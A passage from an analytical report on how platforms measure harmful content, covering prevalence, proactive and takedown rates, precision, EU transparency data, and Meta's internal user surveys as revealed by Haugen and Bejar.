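| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to remove fewer posts by mistake |
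| Q2 2025 | Higher | Efforts to remove fewer posts by mistake |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and workflow |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figure tripled in a year and a half. Some of that increase was real, because Meta had chosen to remove less, and some came from relabelling. Meta didn't say in its explanations how much of the increase came from each, so the series can't be used to work out how much more violent content people saw.

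When YouTube strengthened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, the violative view rate rose slightly as a result, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. This fits YouTube's warning about new bans.

In all of these prevalence cases, the change made the company's figure look worse, which is some evidence of good faith. But the log contains one clear case where a counting change improved a different metric. Until 2023, when a user reported a post, Meta treated the comments under it as reported too. When it stopped doing so, its proactive rate rose for several kinds of violation, even though its systems had not found anything sooner.

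### Ways to lower prevalence without reducing harm

None of these companies' accounts describes a team changing its labels or policies in order to lower prevalence. But the mechanisms that raised the figures above can also lower them, and a team could have an honest reason for making each of the following changes.

The least visible way to lower the estimate would be to check the labeller only when the figure looks too high. Suppose the invented platform's measured prevalence is 0.21% one week and 0.17% the next, by chance. The team investigates the first week, finds that half of the flagged views are false alarms and corrects the figure to about 0.10%. It leaves the second week alone because nothing seems wrong. The correction was accurate, but the two-week average has fallen from 0.19% to less than 0.14%. If the team also rewrites the prompt to avoid those false alarms, and never looks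 for violations the labeller missed, all its later figures will be lower too.

One Pinterest procedure carries some of this risk. Label errors tend to push a rare figure upwards, so Pinterest treats unusual rises as suspect. When an alert fires, it reruns the labeller on the sample and sends experts the flagged posts that most affect the estimate. The reasoning is statistically sound, but rechecking flagged posts can only remove violations from the count. On its own, the procedure would slowly bias the series downwards. Pinterest also has people routinely check a random part of the sample, which should catch a labeller that has become too lenient.

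A company can also narrow the policy, as in step (c) of the earlier example, or move content from one category to another. In the third quarter of 2020, Meta stopped counting "cruel and insensitive" content as hate speech and revised its earlier action counts to match. Facebook's first published prevalence for hate speech covered that same quarter, so there is no earlier public figure to show how much the reclassification lowered it. YouTube's violative view rate excludes spam. In 2025 Google began to count certain channel terminations for deceptive practices under spam instead of misinformation. That entry concerns channels, and nothing in it suggests that the view rate changed, but if YouTube ever reclassified sampled videos in the same way, their views would drop out of the rate.

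Changing the reference set affects the estimate more indirectly, because the set isn't part of the prevalence formula but determines which model and prompt the team may use. If specialists decide that a group of borderline posts is acceptable after all, a strict prompt that flags those posts will score worse and a lenient one will score better. The team then adopts the lenient prompt, and the prevalence estimate falls. Specialists do revise their answers. Dobi and colleagues tested labellers for one policy area after a round of such revisions. The new answers may well be better, but figures from before and after the revision don't measure the same thing.

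Switching models can have a larger effect. In that test, the share of violations Gemini 3.1 Pro found was 4 points higher than a single human reviewer's, and Claude Opus 4.6's share was 14 points lower. Pinterest won't launch a metric unless the AI figure is within a set distance of the human one, which limits how much a switch can change the metric. But if the rule allowed any labeller within 10% of the human figure, a team could switch from one at the top of the range to one at the bottom and report an 18% improvement. The team might do this unintentionally, by trying four acceptable models and choosing the one whose results seemed most plausible, which after a year of hard work would probably be the one with the lowest estimate.

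A recent case at Meta shows how hard it is to tell from published figures whether a change in labelling caused a drop in prevalence. In March 2026 Meta announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. The next enforcement report, released with *Integrity Reports, H2 2026* (2026), showed a drop of about 30% in nudity on Facebook. Meta attributes the drop to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. It doesn't say in its overview whether it used a new labeller for the new figure, or what the old labelling would have shown. Meta's explanation may be entirely right, and violent content rose on both Facebook and Instagram in the same report, so a new labeller can't have lowered every figure. But enforcement and measurement may both have changed in the same half-year, and one series of figures isn't enough to separate their effects.

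### Labelling one sample under both rules

The remedy is to label the same sample twice, once under the old rules and once under the new, and publish both results. Suppose the invented platform measures prevalence from 100,000 random views each quarter, again labels every view correctly, and narrows its policy at the start of the second quarter.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.10% | – |
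| Second quarter | 0.09% | 0.06% |

If the team published only 0.10% and then 0.06%, it would seem to have reduced violating views by 40%. The double labels show that 0.03 percentage points of the drop came from the new wording, which leaves 0.01 points for everything else. The two quarters used different samples, and the margin of error on the difference between them is about 0.027 points, so the remaining drop may be chance and the team has no good evidence that users saw fewer bad posts.

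The effect of the wording, by contrast, is measured quite precisely, at 0.03 percentage points plus or minus 0.011. Both labels apply to the same views, so only the 30 views whose label changed add uncertainty. Two separate samples of the same size would have given a margin of 0.024. From the third quarter on, the team can stop labelling under the old policy and compare new figures with the 0.06% estimate.

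In late 2022, Meta tightened its definition of another metric, the proactive rate, so that content no longer counted as proactive if a user had reported it before Meta acted. It published values under the old and new methods for two quarters, so readers could see that the change made little difference.

When a policy changes, Pinterest's specialists relabel its whole reference set under the new version. Tian and colleagues compare the two sets of labels to chart which posts have moved from acceptable to violating or the other way, which they call the "policy delta". Moderators and engineers can use it to see what kind of content the change affects before anyone alters the enforcement systems. They can't use it to estimate how far prevalence will move, because half of the reference set violates the policy, while almost none of the real views are of violating content. To estimate that, the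 team also has to label the daily sample under both versions.

Teams can treat a new labeller in the same way, by running the old and new models on one sample before the switch. With an AI labeller, this takes little more than a second day's labelling, and a team that has stored its earlier samples can also relabel them with the new model to extend the new series backwards. The comparison needs to happen before the switch because an AI company may withdraw the old model, and nobody can run it after that. Pinterest uses a fixed model version where it can.

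Human reviewers are harder to compare before and after training, because people who have learned to recognize more violations can't unlearn it. A company could train half its reviewers first, give both halves the same posts for a few weeks, and compare their labels. If Meta had published such a comparison in 2025, readers could have told how much of the reported rise in violent content came from the training.

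## Counting removals: what action totals and proactive rates hide

An action count needs no sampling or labelling, but it depends on more than the quality of the team's work:

action count = violating posts × takedown rate / precision

On the invented platform's first day, the count is 1,000 × 5% / 100%, or 50. It would double to 100 if users posted twice as many violations, if the team caught twice the share of them, or if half of everything the team removed broke no rules. Only the second change is an improvement. A stricter policy also raises the count, because more posts then violate it.

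In a recent example, Meta (2026) reports that it acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, an increase of 59%. Over the same period, its estimate of the share of Facebook's daily users who were fake rose from about 4% to 5%. The extra removals may well have kept that share from rising further, but someone who saw only the removals would have thought the problem was shrinking. The counts of banned accounts that AI companies publish can be misread in the same way.

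Spam makes totals even harder to interpret. Each quarter Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook and on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement, according to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025). If spam removals rose by a tenth because one group of spammers posted more for a month, the increase could exceed the total number of posts Meta acted on for violence and incitement that quarter.

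### The violations missing from the proactive rate

Let F be the number of violating posts the company removed after finding them itself, U the number it removed after a user reported them, and M the number it never removed. Then:

proactive rate = F / (F + U)

takedown rate = (F + U) / (F + U + M)

The formula for the proactive rate does not include M. On the invented platform, F is 48, U is 2 and M is 950. If M were 95,000, the takedown rate would fall from 5% to about 0.05%, but the proactive rate would still be 96%.

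A company can also raise the proactive rate by doing less about user reports. If the invented platform's team stopped reading them, the two reported posts would stay up and the rate would rise to 100%. Facebook did something similar around 2019, according to internal documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal and summarized in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*. It cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made its AI look more successful in public statistics than it was.

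The proactive rate is still useful. When Facebook first published it for hate speech, it was 23.6%, so most removals depended on a user reporting the post. By 2021 it was over 97%. Finding posts without waiting for the people they attack to report them is an improvement, even if the rate doesn't measure how many posts Facebook missed.

### Facebook's three figures for hate speech

In 2020 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave Congress a figure of 94% for hate speech. This was the proactive rate, the share of removed hate speech that Facebook had found before a user reported it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power* wrongly describes it as the share of detected hate speech that Facebook removes.

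The next year Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed tens of thousands of pages of internal research. CBS News' *Whistleblower* quotes one document's estimate that "we may action as little as 3-5% of hate" and about 0.6% of violence and incitement. CNN (2021) reported that such figures were low because there was too much content for human reviewers and algorithms struggled to classify posts whose meaning depended on context.

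The 94% and 3–5% figures can both be true. They are close to those of the hypothetical platform, which itself finds 96% of the content it removes but removes only 5% of what it should.

In March 2021 a team of Facebook employees estimated that the company's automated systems were removing posts that generated 3–5% of the views of hate speech. Many reports of the estimate left unclear whether it was a share of posts or of views, but the Journal's more detailed account, as relayed by Fox Business, gives it as a share of views. In mid-2019 a senior engineer had put the figure at 2%. He doubted that Facebook could get beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy, or that it would ever have a model that "captures even a majority of integrity harms".

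The distinction matters because a post that Facebook blocks at upload gets no views. If the estimate counted only actual views, such posts added nothing to the 3–5%, and Facebook may have removed much more than 5% of hateful posts. If its systems mostly caught widely seen posts, Facebook may have removed a smaller share. The estimate therefore doesn't show that Facebook left up at least 95% of hateful posts, as the popular version of the story claims. It also seems to cover only automated removals, although the sentence CBS quotes doesn't include that limit.

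Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied that removals were the wrong measure. He wrote that Facebook automatically removes a post only when it is very confident that the post is hate speech, and demotes less certain cases, because a lower threshold for removal would also catch people who describe or condemn hate speech they have received. He considered prevalence the most important metric, and it had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to 0.05% of views. He also conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

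| Figure | Share of what? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | Hate speech that Facebook removed | Facebook no longer depended on users to find most of what it removed |
| 3–5% | Views of hate speech | Automated removal dealt with a small part of the problem |
| 0.05% | All views on Facebook | An average user rarely saw a post that Facebook's reviewers would label as hate speech |

Rosen was right that prevalence is the better measure of what people saw. Step (b) in the earlier example cut violating views by 60% without changing the takedown rate, so Facebook could have halved its prevalence while still removing very little. But the prevalence of 0.05% is small partly because most of Facebook has nothing to do with hate speech, and it doesn't measure how much of the existing hate speech Facebook stopped. Rosen credited a significant part of the fall to better AI, but we can't confirm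 that from the prevalence series alone.

The low removal figure also matters because the accounts behind demoted posts went unpunished, according to the Journal's documents, so their owners could keep posting.

### Rising counts and falling enforcement in India

Haugen's documents also describe Facebook enforcing its rules unevenly across languages. The Federal's *Unmasking of Facebook; letting problematic content slip past its radar* reports on an internal study, "Communal Conflict in India". Hate speech in Hindi and Bengali shot up in March 2020. Facebook's actions against Bengali posts then fell "almost completely", even though users were reporting more of them. Meanwhile, its actions against English posts rose sharply.

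Since June 2019, the number of hateful posts Facebook acted on per daily user in India had quadrupled, and English posts had contributed the most to the rise. A manager who looked only at the national count would have seen a great success. The manager would not have found the problem in the proactive rate either, because a reported Bengali post that Facebook leaves up is part of M, which drops out of the formula.

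In Assamese, another Indian language, Facebook's AI tools could not detect hate speech, and the company did not begin demoting posts with key hate words until 2020. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that, according to a 2020 summary, 84% of the company's effort against misinformation went to the United States and 16% to the rest of the world. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the company had made progress and had native speakers reviewing posts in more than 70 languages.

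Separate prevalence figures for each language would reveal such gaps, provided that the company samples the language and has labellers who understand it.

### Estimating how much a platform misses

The takedown rate includes M, so it measures what the proactive rate leaves out. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, comes close to requiring platforms to report the takedown rate. They must publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but the Act doesn't define accuracy.

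Wei, Zufall and Jia show in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* why accuracy would be useless if it were defined in the ordinary way, as the share of all decisions that were correct. They built a filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of which people had labelled as toxic. It removed 57,000 comments, of which 33,000 were toxic, so it missed two-thirds of the toxic comments. Its accuracy was still nearly 95%, because most comments were harmless and it left most of those alone. A filter that removed nothing would have scored 94%. If the invented platform had 10 million posts, its team could claim an accuracy of 99.99% on the day it missed 950 violations out of 1,000.

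They argue that platforms should report precision and the takedown rate instead. Precision reflects the Act's protection of free expression, since each false alarm silences someone who broke no rule, and the takedown rate reflects the Act's protection against discriminatory content. Publishing both would show how a platform balances the two protections.

To estimate its takedown rate, a company first multiplies its action count by its precision to get the number of violations it removed. It then labels a random sample of the posts it left up and scales the result to all of them to estimate the number it missed. Like measuring prevalence, this second step takes many more labels when violations are rare. To estimate the share of remaining posts that are violations to within a fifth of its true value, a company needs about 1,500 labels if that share is 5.9%, but about 96,000 if it is 0.1%.

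Stratified sampling reduced the number of labels needed by up to half in a simulation by Wei and colleagues. They recommend strata of equal size, with a small pilot sample from each to decide how to allocate the remaining labels. With too many strata, the pilot samples alone use more labels than the estimate needs.

This makes the takedown rate practical to measure where violations are fairly common. On the invented platform, where only about one remaining post in 10,000 is a violation, a company would need roughly a million labels, and even half a million would be a lot. Weighting by views, as Facebook's internal estimate did, would take far fewer. Violations are 0.10% of views on the invented platform, and with the three strata from the earlier example, the team could measure the number of violating views to the same accuracy with fewer than 30,000 labels.

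Wei and colleagues then tried the method on Reddit, where volunteer moderators run the forums. They estimated how many personal attacks moderators had removed from six forums in December 2022, using 400 labelled comments per forum.

| Forum | Personal attacks among remaining comments | Comments removed | Takedown rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.0% | 0.77% | 10% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 13% |
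| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 0.89% | 18% |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 2.06% | 41% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7.65% | 84% |

The rates are upper limits because the researchers, lacking complete records of the removed comments, assumed that all of them were personal attacks. That assumption barely affects the finding for r/politics, where moderators removed too few comments to have caught many of the attacks. But it makes the figure for r/legaladvice almost meaningless, since moderators there also remove many off-topic comments. If only a tenth of its removals were personal attacks, its takedown rate would be 34%.

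The published margins of error also look too narrow. For r/legaladvice, 1.5% of 400 comments is six personal attacks, too few to estimate the rate to within the 0.25 percentage points the study reports. By the study's own calculation, even a margin of a fifth of the rate would take about 5,000 labels there. For r/politics, a more realistic margin would put the upper limit between about 7% and 15%, which is still low.

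### What the EU makes platforms report

Since September 2023, the EU has also run a public database of individual moderation decisions. Platforms must submit a "statement of reasons" for each restriction they impose (*The DSA Transparency Database*, 2023). In *Big data, small answers*, Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) list monitoring the spread of illegal content as one of the database's three objectives and argue that the database falls short of them. On its own, the database can't do much to track that spread, because it contains only what platforms acted on.

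Platforms must also publish summary reports, and very large platforms must do so twice a year. According to the European Commission, these reports include the number of removals and account terminations, the accuracy of automated systems and information about moderation staff. A common template applies to data from July 2025 onwards. Platforms use it to report accuracy, precision and recall (the takedown rate), both overall and for each of the EU's 24 official languages, so it includes much of what Wei and colleagues wanted.

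The first of these reports came out in February 2026. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared them with 630 million database entries from the same six months. The first two columns of figures below both show the number of actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, so they should match. The last three describe automated moderation.

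| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the report | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube (without ads) | 0.2 million | 30.0 million | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

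YouTube's two counts differ by a factor of more than 170. Snapchat's counts of actions that followed a user's notice of illegal content differ by a factor of almost 600 in the other direction, with 1.76 million in the database and 2,961 in the report. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which source is more accurate. The platforms may have made errors or counted different things under the same heading. Either way, these counts are not a sound basis for ranking platforms by how much they do about harm.

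Even an accurate count of removals would be a poor guide to how much harm they prevent. Pinterest submitted about two statements per monthly user and X submitted 0.003, mainly because X submits only decisions about illegal content. Half of Pinterest's decisions came more than a year after the user created the post. Many of those posts had probably received most of their views by then, so removing them would have prevented little harm.

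The accuracy column confirms Wei and colleagues' warning. Facebook reports 100% accuracy for systems that, by its own figures, miss almost half of all violations, and YouTube reports 99% for systems that miss nearly all of them. YouTube's figures are consistent only if about 1.1% of the items in its test were violations and the software missed virtually all of them. It seems more likely that YouTube defined the metric in an unusual way than that its moderation as a whole fails this badly, especially since the reported recall for advertisements is 99.96%.

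Facebook's 52% is an overall figure for automated systems in an EU report, while the 3–5% in the Haugen documents concerned views of hate speech, so the two figures don't show a tenfold improvement.

Only Facebook and Instagram reported these metrics for all 24 EU languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported them by country, and Pinterest reported them by neither language nor country. Complete reports by language could reveal a collapse like the one in Bengali, but only for EU languages.

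### Counting wrongful removals

A safety team can also do harm by removing posts that break no rules. In December 2025, Meta began publishing global figures for such mistakes. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how reviewers relabel a sample of the content Meta acted on. This takes far fewer labels than estimating the takedown rate, because mistakes among removals are common. If precision is 90%, meaning that 90% of the actions were correct, 1,000 labels give a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points.

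Meta's second metric, *false positive volume*, is the number of items it wrongly removed. Meta calculates it separately for each kind of violation and adds up the results:

false positive volume = Σ A_h × (1 − P_h)

Suppose a company removes 300 million items as spam with a precision of 95%, meaning that 95% of those removals are correct, and 8 million posts as incitement with a precision of 70%. It wrongly removes 15 million items as spam and 2.4 million posts as incitement. Its overall precision is 94%, which would suggest fewer than half a million mistakes about incitement.

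For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, meaning that up to about one removal in ten was a mistake. It also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content people produced. The second error rate is much lower because the same mistakes are divided by all content instead of by removals. Meta put total content at hundreds of billions of items, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrongful removals for every hundred billion.

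If a team removes twice as much content at the same precision, its false positive volume doubles. A team could meet a target for false positive volume by removing less, or a target for precision by removing only the most obvious cases. Neither metric counts the violations left up as a result.

### Meta's looser enforcement in 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It continued to search for illegal and severe violations but relied more on user reports for less severe ones. It also switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes and required more confidence before a removal. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks.

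Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that spam removals fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025, while fake account removals fell from 1.4 billion to 1 billion. Facebook acted on 3.4 million hateful posts, the fewest since 2018. The proactive rate also fell in several policy areas, which is expected when a company chooses to wait for user reports.

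Meta said that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of the first quarter, and later put the reduction at more than 75%. This benefited the people whose posts stayed up. But a company that halves its removals at the same precision also halves its mistakes, so the reduction doesn't show that Meta became equally better at telling violations from other posts. If precision rose from 85% to 90%, which is roughly what Meta's global estimates suggest, mistakes per removal fell by only a third. To cut total mistakes by 75%, Meta would also have had to cut removals by more than 60%. This is a rough estimate, because the American figures may differ from the global ones.

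Social Media Today objects that Meta's systems could have caught more of the harmful content, and that the company presents letting it through as a gain. The prevalence figures partly support this. Meta's effort to avoid mistakes contributed to the rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook in the first half of 2025 (see the previous section). Bullying and harassment also rose in the first quarter, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed this increase to a spike in March and reported little change for most other violations.

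If removals can fall this far while prevalence hardly moves, many of the earlier removals may have prevented few views, like the 500 obscure posts in step (a). That would be a good argument for Meta's change. But hate speech prevalence may also have stayed stable because Meta had rewritten its rules to allow some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it used to ban, which lowers prevalence in the same way as step (c). For this reason, SMEX (2025), a digital rights group, argues that the reported stability probably doesn't reflect what was happening on Meta's platforms. Meta could have answered this objection by labelling one sample of views from early 2025 under both the old and the new rules.

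## When users report harm that the rules do not cover

Prevalence, the takedown rate and action counts all depend on comparing posts with a written policy, so a comment that upsets a user but breaks no rule changes none of them. A company can also ask users what happened to them. Meta did this for years but mostly didn't publish the answers.

Much of what outsiders know about these surveys comes from Arturo Bejar. He ran the engineering and product teams that worked to keep Facebook's users safe from 2009 to 2015, and returned from 2019 to 2021 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. He later released *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, a set of papers that includes screenshots of the surveys' internal pages.

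### Asking users about the past week

Meta's standing survey, the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS), asked Facebook and Instagram users about problems such as bullying, nudity, hate speech and fake accounts, and about lesser annoyances such as clickbait.

For each problem, TRIPS measured perceived reach over the last seven days, reputational reach, and perceived intensity, all as percentages. Reputational reach is the share of people who had only heard about the problem, from friends or in the news. Perceived intensity comes from a follow-up question about how bad the problem was, which went only to people who had experienced it themselves.

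Problems can rank differently by reach than by intensity. On a TRIPS dashboard from February 2021, nudity had a perceived reach of about 11% and an intensity of about 54%, compared with about 26% and 44% for false or misleading content. People who saw nudity were more likely to rate the experience as intense, but multiplying reach by intensity suggests that about 6% of all respondents had an intense experience with nudity, compared with 11% for false content.

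The researchers offered the answer "yes, but more than 7 days ago" to reduce over-reporting. Someone who had a terrible experience a month ago wants to mention it, and may answer "yes" if the only other choice is "no", which would inflate the weekly figure.

The TRIPS team wanted product teams to use the survey to check whether their changes made a difference users noticed. But TRIPS could not yet connect an answer to a particular post. The team hoped to make that possible within two years.

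In mid-2021 Instagram ran a more detailed survey of about 238,000 users, called BEEF (Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework). It found that 51% of users had had a bad or harmful experience on Instagram in the previous seven days. State of Tennessee's *Civil Enforcement Complaint*, from a lawsuit against Meta, gives more of the results:

| In the last seven days | All users | Aged 13–15 | Aged 16–17 |
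|---|---|---|---|
| Witnessed bullying | 28.3% | 27.2% | 29.4% |
| Were the target of bullying | 8.1% | 10.8% | – |
| Received unwanted advances | 11.9% | 13.0% | 14.1% |
| Saw self-harm content | 6.7% | 8.4% | – |

On 5 October 2021, the day Frances Haugen testified to Congress, Bejar emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives about the survey. He wrote that 1% of people with a bad experience reported it, and that 2% of those who reported it got the content taken down. Out of a million users, 510,000 would have had a bad experience in a week, 5,100 would have reported it, and 102 would have seen the content removed, or 0.02% of those with a bad experience.

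### Why 24.4% became 13%

According to the same email, 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances in the previous week. That figure was wrong, and Bejar has since explained how the mistake happened.

Instagram ran the survey in two parts. The first asked whether people had any bad experiences in the last seven days. Only those who said yes went on to the second part, where they also gave their age, so the tables by age left out everyone who answered no. Company researchers had given Bejar figures from those tables, and he passed them on as shares of all users of that age. He later obtained the adjusted figures and used them in an email to Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram.

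Suppose Instagram had surveyed 1,000 users aged 13 to 15, and 533 of them reported a bad experience of some kind. If 130 of those had received an unwanted advance, that would be 24.4% of the users who reported a bad experience and 13.0% of everyone surveyed. The correction changed the denominator, not the number of teenagers who reported an advance.

The adjustment also lowered the share of this age group who had been bullied, from 21.8% to 10.8%. Those figures imply that about 495 of the 1,000 had a bad experience, but the figures for advances imply 533. Rounding can't explain the difference, so the researchers probably adjusted for something else too, perhaps because some people skipped questions.

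People still cite the uncorrected numbers. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, Bejar (2023) told a Senate subcommittee about the revision to 13%, but gave the 21.8% for bullying without its correction. He also repeated another figure from the unadjusted table, that 39.4% of this age group had felt worse after comparing themselves with others.

Even after the correction, about one in eight of Instagram's youngest permitted users said they had received an unwanted sexual advance in a single week.

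### Bejar's argument and Meta's reply

In his email, Bejar gave the example of his daughter, then 16, who had posted about cars on Instagram. Someone commented "Get back to the kitchen." The comment upset her, but he thought it came nowhere near breaking the rules. She could delete it or block the person who wrote it, but that person could then do the same to someone else.

He argues that Meta pays attention to what it measures, even using metrics to decide how many people work in a department, and that its main safety metric covers only violations. If most distress comes from things the rules allow, the company can keep lowering prevalence while most of its users' bad experiences continue. For example, the teenagers who compared themselves with others and felt worse may have been looking at ordinary holiday photographs, which no sensible policy would ban.

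Bejar says that by 2015, his team at Facebook knew that well over 90% of the problems people reported did not break company policy. When teenagers reported their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to an outsider in half the cases. According to a later Facebook presentation, based on data from 2018, users rated borderline content just as harmful as violating content.

This is decent evidence that the gap is large, but not of how large it is. The 90% describes what people reported, and since very few people report anything, those reports may not be typical of what upsets users. In his 2021 email, Bejar wrote that nobody at the company knew what share of the content behind these experiences broke the rules. He suggested it might be in single digits and asked for research to find out.

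By 2023 he was more certain, and told the Senate that Meta's approach addressed only "a fraction of a percent" of the harm. He may have had the 0.02% in mind. But that figure counts only removals that followed a user's report. It excludes everything Instagram removed before anyone complained and every post it demoted, so it doesn't measure the share of harm Meta prevented.

Bejar wants users to have an easy way to flag unwanted contact and say why it was unwanted, and he wants the people who caused it to receive private feedback. He doesn't want Meta to ban much more. In studies at Facebook, 90% of people whose posts had been reported said they had not meant to upset anyone. If that is true, many of them might stop once they knew they had. A team judged by its action count or by prevalence would get no credit for this, because the prevented comments would not have broken any rules.

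Meta replied that it uses both prevalence and surveys, and that the survey did not define its terms precisely. Meta did use both, at least in the period Bejar describes, when it had a team running TRIPS and an internal page for teams that wanted to set goals based on it. But that doesn't address his complaint that Meta told the public about only one of the two measures.

The second point is stronger for some questions than others. "Bad or harmful experience" is so broad that the 51% is hard to interpret. Bejar proposes that future surveys ask teenagers, in a single question, whether someone has insulted or disrespected them, spread rumours about them, threatened them or excluded them. A teenager could answer yes because of a death threat or because they weren't invited to a party. Vagueness matters less for unwanted sexual advances, because only the person who received one can say whether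 it was unwanted.

### How a low prevalence and a high weekly reach can both be true

In the third quarter of 2021, Meta reported that 0.05–0.06% of views on Instagram were of content that broke its rules on bullying and harassment. In the survey from about the same time, 28.3% of users said they had witnessed bullying within a week. The second number is about 500 times the first, but prevalence is a rate per view and the survey gives a rate per user per week. The gap therefore doesn't prove that either number is wrong or that nearly all bullying is within the rules.

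On the invented platform, a million users each see 700 posts a week. If violating views fall on users at random, the share of users who see at least one in a week is

weekly reach = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the prevalence and n is the number of posts each person sees. With a prevalence of 0.10% and 700 posts, the weekly reach is 50%. Half of all users would see a violating post every week on a platform where 99.9% of views are fine.

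Real violations don't fall at random, and prevalence alone puts only loose limits on the weekly reach:

| How the week's 700,000 violating views are distributed | Users who see at least one |
|---|---|
| The same 1,000 people get all of them | 0.1% |
| They fall at random | 50% |
| Nobody gets more than one | 70% |

With Instagram's actual figures, the formula gives a weekly reach of 28.3% if the average user saw about 600 posts a week, or 86 a day. That many posts is realistic, since ordinary users can see thousands of items a month. Bullying that broke Meta's rules could therefore, in principle, account for the entire survey result.

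It probably doesn't account for all of the 28.3%. Some people see far more bullying than others, so the violations reach fewer people, and people scroll past many violations without noticing or remembering them. Some of the 28.3% must then come from posts within the rules, as Bejar says, but comparing the two percentages can't show how much.

The figures for self-harm content can be reconciled in a similar way. Meta said that it made up less than 0.05% of views, while 6.7% of users said they had seen some within a week. If each user had 700 views a week, a prevalence of 0.01% would be enough to produce the 6.7% figure.

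The two measures differ most for private messages, which barely affect prevalence even when a platform samples them. If 13% of the invented platform's users each received one unwanted sexual message in a week, and all of those messages broke the rules, they would add less than 0.02 percentage points to prevalence.

So Meta is right that there is no contradiction. But a parent who reads that 0.05% of views are of bullying content will probably conclude that a child is unlikely to see any, which is wrong on Meta's own figures. Meta could have prevented the misunderstanding by publishing the weekly reach next to the prevalence.

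A company could measure how much distress falls outside its rules by asking people who report a bad experience to identify the post or message that caused it, then having reviewers label whether it broke the rules. Bejar asked for this research in his email, and it would need the link between answers and posts that the TRIPS team hoped to build. It would also require labeling fewer posts than measuring prevalence does, because violations should be much more common among posts that upset people than among all views. If 5% of 1,000 such posts broke the rules, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points.

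### What can go wrong with a survey

With 238,000 respondents, BEEF's headline figure of 51% has little sampling error. If the respondents were a simple random sample of users, the margin of error would be 0.2 percentage points. The figures for separate age groups are less precise. But a larger sample does not reduce errors that push all the answers in one direction.

Survey respondents misremember dates. Suppose 13% of users receive an unwanted advance in a given week, and respondents tend to count anything from the last ten days as the last seven. If advances arrive at a steady rate, about 18% would say yes. The extra answer option in TRIPS should reduce this error, but it can't correct for people who misplace an event by a few days. Forgetting lowers the reported rate, and probably affects mild experiences more than frightening ones.

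Most users who receive a survey invitation ignore it, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. If 10% of users had a bad experience and they were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the survey result would be 18%. If they were half as likely to respond, because they were fed up with the app, it would be 5%. People upset enough to leave the app receive no survey.

Some of these errors matter less for trends. If respondents exaggerate by the same amount every month, a fall in perceived reach is still real. But a wave of news stories about bullying could make people more likely to remember it, or to call an argument bullying. Researchers can use the question about reputational reach to check for this, because a jump in what people have heard about would be a sign that publicity might be affecting the answers.

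A safety team can't lower perceived reach by narrowing a policy, but it could change the survey questions. Splitting one broad question into four narrow ones, or moving the broad question to the end of a long questionnaire, might change the results as much as a new labeller changes measured prevalence.

Management can also restrict access to a survey or stop running it. According to State of Tennessee, Instagram designed BEEF to track its progress every half-year. By the end of September 2021, an employee was complaining that the results went only to private groups "to avoid leaks" and that access had shrunk to a secret group of 66 people. A new rule required the communications team to review research findings before researchers could share them with colleagues. These are allegations, although Tennessee quotes internal messages to support them.

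Bejar understands that in 2023, during what Meta called its "year of efficiency", the company eliminated about half of the Facebook research team that did this kind of work. Few people outside Meta would notice if it stopped a survey it had never published, whereas dropping its prevalence figures would leave a noticeable gap in its regular reports.

For this reason Bejar wants governments to make platforms survey teenagers continuously and publish the results every quarter, broken down by age and by where in the app the harm happened. He also wants penalties if fewer than 90% of teenagers say that they know what to do when something bad happens and that doing it helps. That question has its own wording problem, because a teenager who knows where the report button is but finds it useless can't answer it properly.

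### Tennessee's claim against the prevalence reports

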